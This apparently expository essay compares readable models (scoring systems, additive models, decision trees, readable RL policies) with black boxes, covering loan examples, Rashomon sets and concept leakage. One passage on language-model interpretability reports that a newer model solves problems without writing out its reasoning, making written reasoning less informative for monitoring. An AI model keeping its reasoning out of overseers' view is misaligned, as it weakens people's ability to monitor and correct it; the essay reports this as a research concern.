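A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin shows one, learned by an algorithm called RiskSLIM, for the risk of arrest within three years of release:

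| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The published risks follow the formula

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - \text{score}}},$$

so the risk is 27% at a score of 0, 50% at 1 and 73% at 2. If the man of 22 has two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, he scores 2. At 25 he would score 1, and his risk would fall to 50%.

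Doctors have long written scoring systems like this by hand. RiskSLIM instead searches for the whole-number points, from −10 to 10, that best balance fit to the data against the number of facts used. A judge can also see what the score omits. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges who use it do not know this.

An additive model replaces the points with curves. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes how such models grew out of linear regression, with a curve called a shape function in place of each feature's fixed weight:

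$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

The earlier loan model is additive, with the debt curve $4x_1 - x_1^2$ and the straight income line $2x_2$. If the bank published graphs of both, the applicant could read the effect of any repayment from them. The impossibility theorem shows that complete and linear attributions cannot guarantee this.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants in a competition to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it, but a readable additive model won a prize. Rudin, who was on the winning team, reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the explained black boxes on these data.

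Many additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which people can draw as contour maps. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that popular methods often learn maps too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or to check against knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a single smooth hill or dip. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted ones. A comparison that counts every additive model as readable may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by choosing one that people can read.

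### How much accuracy readable models give up

Rudin gives a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. The larger a dataset's Rashomon set, which is the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, the more likely it is to include a simple model. This is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a particular dataset or that anyone can find it.

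Recent comparisons support a modest version of her claim. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) introduced a neural network designed to be readable. The network matched the boosted-tree method XGBoost on two datasets and performed slightly worse on three others.

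The choice of readable model affects accuracy. In Thackshanaramana's study of 24 datasets, logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate than the tree models, but it is one of the least flexible readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of readable models on 216 real datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines, a type of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently ahead for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. A bank that tries only one readable method may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by replacing a black box. The study did not include black boxes, so it cannot measure that loss.

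Black boxes still make the most accurate predictions on tabular data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models, including an Explainable Boosting Machine, on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. The best predictions came from combining several types of model, and no person could follow such a combination. The main ranking uses Elo scores, in which a 400-point lead means that a model should win about 91% of comparisons. Elo scores count wins but not their size, so a model could rank far behind while losing each comparison by a tiny margin.

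The size of the performance gap between a black box and a readable model matters to a bank. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a readable additive model. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the black box would put about 83 in the wrong order and the additive model about 100, which is a small but real loss.

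*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* defends black boxes by building a new predictor from a method's explanations and measuring how much less accurate it is than the black box. Because the loss was small, the paper concludes that one can keep the black box's accuracy and give up little of what a readable model would have shown. This test is useful for measuring the limits of an approximation. But if a readable predictor built from the explanations is nearly as accurate as the black box, the bank could use it to make the decisions, as Rudin would recommend. A small average loss also doesn't establish that any one applicant's explanation is right.

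All these comparisons use fixed datasets, and Rudin objects that real projects do not work that way. She helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because her team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Benchmarks do not measure this benefit, although a single project cannot show how often it outweighs a small loss of accuracy.

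Rudin suggests a legal rule that would prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A company could escape this rule by pointing to a gap as small as the one between 0.917 and 0.900. Her weaker proposal seems more practical. It would require companies introducing a black box to also report how accurate readable methods are. A regulator could then judge whether the gap justifies the black box, and a company that made only a token attempt at a readable model would risk criticism.

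Without such a rule, companies have little reason to try building readable models. A company would struggle to sell a licence for three rules that anyone can copy, and Rudin adds that readable models often take more computation and expertise to build. Secrecy also makes failures harder to investigate. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed ratings from a company's secret air-quality model. The ratings listed the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why the ratings were wrong.

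### Images, language and general-purpose agents

The case for readable models is much weaker outside tabular data. A rule about a single pixel means nothing to a person, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that deep networks generally perform best where data is plentiful.

Rudin offers a partly readable network for images. It learns typical parts of each kind of bird, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and classifies a new photograph by a weighted sum of its similarities to these parts. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. A person can inspect the final sum but not why two heads count as similar, because a deep network still computes the similarities.

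No readable model is nearly as capable as a large language model or the general-purpose agents built on one. Researchers have instead tried to make the networks themselves readable by breaking them down into parts that people can understand. This was long the main aim of the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team had shifted towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a network's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Translating a model's internal activity into text was more successful, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

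A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model that is better at this can leave more of its reasoning out of what it writes.

Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Others are more optimistic. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that individual neurons in language models activate sparsely, and that people can describe them concisely and predict when they will fire. This would make the networks less opaque than many researchers had assumed. But a decision may depend on many neurons at once, so a short description of each would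 still not give an applicant a readable reason.

A bank that wants to use a language model can still keep the decision readable, as the SCoBots did in Pong by passing a detector's list of objects to a decision tree. The language model could extract the applicant's income and debts from her documents, and a scoring system could decide on the loan. Nobody could see how the language model found the figures, but the applicant could check them against the documents.

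## Which conflicts remain when the model is readable

Suppose the bank follows Rudin's advice and decides on loans with a logistic regression that uses only two features. With debt in thousands, an applicant's log-odds of repaying are

$$4 - 0.5 \times \text{debt} - 1 \times \text{missed payments}.$$

An applicant who owes 6,000 and has missed two payments has log-odds of −1, or a 27% chance of repaying. Suppose the average applicant owes 5,000 and has missed 0.5 payments, which gives log-odds of 1.

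Explanation methods still disagree about this model. The gradient of the log-odds is −0.5 for debt and −1 for missed payments, which ranks missed payments first. Gradient times input gives −3 and −2, which ranks debt first. SHAP compares her with the average applicant and gives −0.5 and −1.5, which makes missed payments three times as important as debt. Krishna and colleagues found similar disagreement on real logistic regressions, sometimes about as much as on neural networks.

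But nobody needs these methods to find out what the model did. She can work out for herself that repaying 2,000 would raise her log-odds to 0 and her chance of repaying to 50%. All three lists also follow from the formula, so anyone puzzled by them can see which question each one answers. Reading the formula therefore resolves any conflict between methods about what the model computes. It also removes the conflicts between repeated runs of one method, because it involves no random sampling. The bank still has to decide which feature to call the main reason in its letter, and that depends on whom it compares her with.

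Reading a model's own steps can create a conflict. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with a sufficient income and a good credit history. One decision tree checks income first and rejects the applicant immediately if it is too low, while another checks credit history first. The two trees always make the same decision, but for an applicant who fails both conditions, the first tree's path gives low income as the reason and the second tree's path gives poor credit history. SHAP would give the same explanation for both trees because it depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. The bank can avoid the problem by listing every condition the applicant fails, including those the tree never reached.

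### A trillion good trees

The bank also has to choose among readable models that make different predictions, and there can be a great many of them. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, presented the first method for listing every near-best tree on real datasets. They score a tree $t$ by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, where a leaf is an endpoint at which the tree makes a prediction:

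$$\text{Obj}(t) = \text{error rate of } t + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves in } t.$$

A tree belongs to the Rashomon set if its score is at most $1 + \epsilon$ times the lowest score. Ten yes/no features allow more than $9 \times 10^{20}$ trees with up to four levels of questions, far too many to check individually. The TreeFARMS method instead builds trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it works out the lowest score that any completion could reach. If that score is too high, it discards all the completions at once.

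On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees within 10% of the best score. On the COMPAS data, it found about a trillion within 15%. These counts overstate the number of different explanations, because trees that apply the same tests in a different order count separately and 15% is a generous tolerance. If the best tree scored 0.35, the set would include trees of the same size that made five more mistakes per 100 people.

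The range of a feature's importance across all these trees is more informative than the number of trees. In a dataset on who accepts a coupon for a bar, the features that record how often people go to bars were the most important in every good tree, so they matter whichever good tree someone picks. In the COMPAS data, features based on the number of prior offences were very important in some good trees, but that doesn't show that every good tree needs them.

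Retraining is a poor way to discover this range. TreeFARMS took about 46 seconds on the Monk2 dataset. In that time, a standard method for sampling trees found only 488 distinct trees. Most trees from this and the other usual methods were not good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. A bank that retrains its model 25 times and gets the same main reason each time has learned that its training procedure is stable, but other good models may still give different reasons.

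Xin and colleagues also prove a result that helps to explain why Breiman's trees changed so much when he removed a few cases. If someone removes $K$ of the $n$ cases, the tree that is best for the remaining cases was already in the original Rashomon set, provided that

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{2K}{n \times \text{Obj}(t^*)},$$

where $t^*$ is the original best tree. With a best score of 0.3 and 1% of cases removed, a tolerance of 6.7% is enough. The new tree may look quite different, but it was nearly the best one before. A bank with a complete list could therefore see in advance which reasons a small change in its data might produce.

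Such lists are becoming easier to make. *VAR* (2025) reports that researchers can also enumerate Rashomon sets for additive models. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate method for trees that regularly recovers almost the whole set with orders of magnitude less time and memory. Both this paper and Xin and colleagues treat the choice of models as an advantage, since users can pick a good model that also fits their knowledge of the subject. The choice is useful, but it would also let a bank pick the model with the most convenient reasons. Each refusal letter would accurately describe that model's reasons, and an applicant could not know that an equally accurate model would have approved her.

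### Additive models that tell different stories

Additive models have the same problem. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several kinds of generalised additive model (GAM) on ten datasets. On the COMPAS data, four of them had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, a range much smaller than the variation between repeated splits of the data. Yet the graph for race showed a strong effect in a model made of smooth curves and essentially none in a sparse version of the Explainable Boosting Machine. In the smooth model, predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay, but in another model that favours flat lines, length of stay had no effect.

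The disagreement over race comes partly from how the models learn. The standard Explainable Boosting Machine fits the features in turn, so each one can account for some of the remaining error. The sparse version always fits whichever feature reduces the error most, so stronger features that correlate with race can absorb its effect. When Chang and colleagues removed race from the standard version, its loss rose by only 0.1%, so race added very little to the predictions once the model had the other features. A flat graph for race shows that the model makes no direct use of race, but the model may still treat racial groups differently because race can influence the predictions through other features.

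For discovering bias, Chang and colleagues recommend models that spread effects over more features, though they accept that there is no easy way to judge which graph is closer to the true causes. Their recommendation seems right for an auditor, who can investigate a suspicious effect but may never notice one that is missing from the model's graphs.

A readable model can reveal errors in the data, but whether it does depends on the type of model. In records of intensive-care patients, one measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen to the blood was often missing, mostly for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value of 332. The Explainable Boosting Machine revealed the problem by showing a sudden drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. The smooth model could not represent so sharp a drop, and it underestimated the risk for patients with values near 332.

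The graph for blood pressure also dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which is plausible. But when they later generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, tree-based additive models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Such a graph shows a doctor exactly how the model uses blood pressure, but some of the dips may come from the model rather than the patients.

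### How coefficients can swap

A model with two features shows how cheaply an effect can move from one feature to another. Suppose repayment depends equally on an applicant's own income $x_1$ and her neighbourhood's income $x_2$, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise also has a variance of 1. Now take a model that shifts an amount $\delta$ of weight from one income to the other, $(1+\delta)x_1 + (1-\delta)x_2$. Its predictions differ from the best ones by $\delta(x_1 - x_2)$, so if the two incomes have a correlation of $\rho$, its mean squared error rises by

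$$\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 - x_2)^2\big] = 2\delta^2(1 - \rho).$$

The best possible error is 1, the variance of the noise. The table shows the error of four models:

| Weight on own income | Weight on neighbourhood's income | Error if $\rho = 0.5$ | Error if $\rho = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.02 |
| −1 | 3 | 5 | 1.08 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the bank can give all the weight to either income and raise the error by 2%. If it accepts an 8% increase, it can even use a model in which a higher personal income counts against the applicant. All four formulas are equally easy to read.

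More data helps find the true weights. Least squares, the usual way of fitting such a model, estimates $\delta$ with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{2n(1-\rho)}$ from $n$ past borrowers. With 100 borrowers the standard error is 0.71, so weights of 1.7 and 0.3, in either order, would not be unusual. With 10,000 it is 0.07, and both weights will be close to 1. Even then, which income ranks first depends on chance, because the two matter equally.

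### Concepts that carry hidden information

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* proposes to narrow the choice among models by fixing a library of concepts before training. Every model must then build its output from the same concepts and define a concept's absence in the same way. Two training runs can still give the concepts different weights, so their explanations may conflict, but they can be compared directly.

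This approach belongs to a wider family, concept bottleneck models. As Delfosse and colleagues describe them, one network $g$ turns the raw input $x$ into a list of named concepts $c$, and a second model $f$ makes the prediction from the concepts alone:

$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c).$$

If $f$ is simple, a person can read how the prediction follows from the concepts. But this helps only if each concept means what its name suggests.

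Suppose a network reads applicants' bank statements and scores each person between 0 and 1 for the concept "stable job", and a second model uses that score to predict repayment. The network could give 0.95 to people with stable jobs in rich areas and 0.90 to people with stable jobs in poor ones. A reader would take both scores to mean yes, but if the second model multiplies the score by 20, the gap of 0.05 becomes a full point of log-odds, enough to raise a 50% chance of repaying to 73%. The bank would tell the applicant that her job had counted, but not that her address had counted as well. Researchers call this concept leakage. It can arise unintentionally because training both parts together rewards the network for passing on any information that improves the predictions.

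Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with images of handwritten digits. They gave a model only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. Neither concept should help to tell whether other digits are odd or even, but the model could use the concept scores to do so better than chance.

One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to the second model, which discards small differences. This can reduce accuracy, since a score of 0.51 then counts the same as one of 0.99. Another is to train the two parts separately, as in the SCoBots of Delfosse and colleagues, whose object detector is not trained to improve the choice of actions. Separate training therefore doesn't reward passing on extra information, though the scores may still carry some by accident. Neither remedy ensures that the second model uses the right concepts. In Pong, the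 concepts were accurate, but the agent still relied on the opponent's paddle until the researchers removed it from the list of concepts.

### Readers who miss large errors

Even seeing a model's exact formula may not help people notice when it is wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

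People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict for a new apartment, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The model badly overpriced some unusual apartments, such as small ones with three bathrooms, because a linear model adds the same amount for every bathroom. People who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting these errors than people who saw only the predictions. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

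This result is consistent with Rudin's point that readable models help expose mistakes, because she has in mind experts who study one model for weeks. A loan officer with a few minutes for each application is more like the participants, and may find a warning that an applicant is unlike any past borrower more useful than a list of weights.

### From explanations of single states to a readable policy

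The main reason the self-driving taxi went left differed between states, although the taxi always followed the same rule. Anyone who knows the rule can see that these reasons don't conflict, so a readable policy would remove much of this kind of apparent conflict.

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, argue that explanations of single states cannot replace such a rule. Shapley values may build trust if they match people's intuitions in enough states, but they do not let anyone reproduce the agent's behaviour or predict its next action. Li and colleagues therefore use Shapley values as raw material for a readable policy. Their method, which they later named SILVER, has five steps:

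1. Run the trained agent and compute the Shapley values of the features in each state it visits.
2. Treat each state's Shapley values as a point, and group the points into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. Find points about equally far from the centres of two clusters, where the agent should be undecided between two actions.
4. Look up the original states that those points came from.
5. Fit a straight-line formula to those states, and use it as the boundary between the two actions.

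They tested the method on CartPole, a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The state consists of the cart's position $x$ and velocity $\dot{x}$, and the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\dot{\theta}$. For an agent trained with an algorithm called DQN, the boundary is

$$f = -0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018.$$

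The policy pushes left if $f$ is positive and right otherwise. Suppose the cart is at rest in the centre, and the pole leans right by 0.1 and is swinging back at 0.05. Then $f$ is −0.077 and the policy pushes right, to move the cart under the pole. If the pole is instead swinging back at 0.2, $f$ is 0.073 and the policy pushes left to slow the pole. A person could not work out the action in the second state from any list of Shapley values for the first.

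Li and colleagues made such formulas for agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C. All three formulas got the maximum score of 500 over ten test runs. A simple formula is therefore enough for CartPole, but because scores cannot exceed 500, they can't show whether the formulas behave like the networks.

The second test was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. Li and colleagues report that the formulas from the PPO and A2C agents did better than the original networks, while the one from the DQN agent did slightly worse. The DQN formula makes sense, since it roughly makes the car accelerate in the direction it is already moving. But the other two formulas, as printed, always make the car accelerate right. The A2C formula, for example, makes it accelerate left only if it is moving left faster than about 0.12, and the standard simulator limits its speed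 to 0.07. A car that always accelerates right never gets out of the valley, so the paper must contain misprints or use rescaled inputs that it doesn't mention. A reader can find such a problem in a formula with a few minutes' arithmetic, which would be impossible with the weights of a neural network.

The Shapley values may also be unnecessary. For a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, they add up to the action minus the average action. Suppose "left" counts as 0 and "right" as 1, and the agent goes right half the time. The values then add up to 0.5 in every state where it goes right and −0.5 in every state where it goes left. Clustering the values at best recovers which action the agent took, which anyone running the agent can record directly.

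### What ReShap adds

Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* that clustering becomes unreliable with more than two actions, because a state may lie close to several clusters. They labeled each boundary point with the action the original policy would take there. But the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man make only 36 pairs, so each readable policy for that game had to learn from 36 points.

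ReShap, the later method by Qian and colleagues, drops the boundary points. It runs the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, records the action in every state the agent visits, and fits a readable model to all of these pairs. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which features matter. The table shows the return of each readable policy as a percentage of the original agent's:

| Game and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
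|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The table leaves out the A2C agents for the first two games because they took the same action in every state and were trivial to copy. Linear regression did badly because it predicts the action's number, as if action 6 lay halfway between actions 5 and 7. The numbering is arbitrary, so averaging the numbers of two sensible actions may give an unrelated action that makes no sense in that state.

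The trees' results are impressive for Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, but they are readable only in form. Their inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, so a rule such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" means nothing to a player. The printed trees also show only three levels, while the scores come from the full trees. LunarLander is more promising because its features are physical quantities. One branch of its PPO tree fires the main engine if the lander is falling fast enough and is not rotating too quickly in one direction.

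Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out a Ms. Pac-Man tree's actions and rate their trust in it. But the four questions use feature values in the thousands, which fit the tree in the 2025 paper and not the new one, so the study seems to have tested a policy that ReShap has replaced.

Readable policies can also conflict with each other. For CartPole, the formula that Li and colleagues derived from a PPO agent gives the pole's angle the same weight as its angular velocity, while ReShap's gives the angle 6.5 times as much. The two policies perform about equally well. Each team trained its own agents, so the difference may come from the agents, the methods or both.

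### Deploying the policy or describing the black box

A readable formula removes the conflicts only if it is the policy that controls the cart, because then any explanation read from it is true. If the neural network still controls the cart and the formula only describes it, the formula is another post-hoc explanation and may be wrong in any state where the two would act differently.

In LunarLander, the logistic regression based on the DQN agent earned nearly twice the agent's return but chose the same action in only 73% of states. The tree chose the agent's action in 78% of states but earned less than half the agent's return. An operator who wants to land safely should therefore deploy the logistic regression. The tree would be slightly better for investigating why the original agent crashed, though its action would still differ from the agent's in more than a fifth of states.

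Even a deployed formula explains only the agent's actions, not their outcomes. The CartPole formula gives the action in every state, but not how that action affects the agent's return, which also depends on how the cart and pole move.

### Transparent policies that are hard to predict

Knowing how a policy chooses each action may not be enough to predict how well it will do. Rareş Polenciuc studied this in a 2025 bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*. Polenciuc trained decision trees on recorded movements of simulated robots. Each tree received the robot's state, the time, and a target, which was the total reward the robot should still try to earn. After every step, the software subtracted the reward just earned from the target.

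The initial target had a large and erratic effect on the score. One tree for a hopping robot scored 113.5 with an initial target of 0.90 and 58.6 with a target of 0.85. With a different random seed, the lower target scored higher, at 97.8 compared with 88.9. The tree's rules can be read, but no one could have predicted these scores from them.

The same robot in the same position may also act differently because it has earned a different amount of reward so far, which changes the target its policy takes as input. The explanations of the two actions would not contradict each other, since the inputs differ. But someone watching the robot can't see the target, and an investigator would need the full history of rewards to explain a single movement.

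This is limited evidence against readable policies. The detailed results come from one task, and the tree had up to 30 levels and no limit on the number of leaves, so nobody could have read it in practice. Polenciuc argues, plausibly, that a hidden target could make even a small tree unpredictable, but the thesis does not report a similar test on a small tree.

The thesis gives stronger evidence that small trees perform worse. On nine tasks, the trees small enough for a person to read were far too weak to use. Trees with at most three levels or eight leaves had an average score of 8.0, and those with at most five levels or 32 leaves averaged 10.7. Trees without a limit on their leaves averaged 63.6, and a combination of 1,000 trees averaged 76.8.
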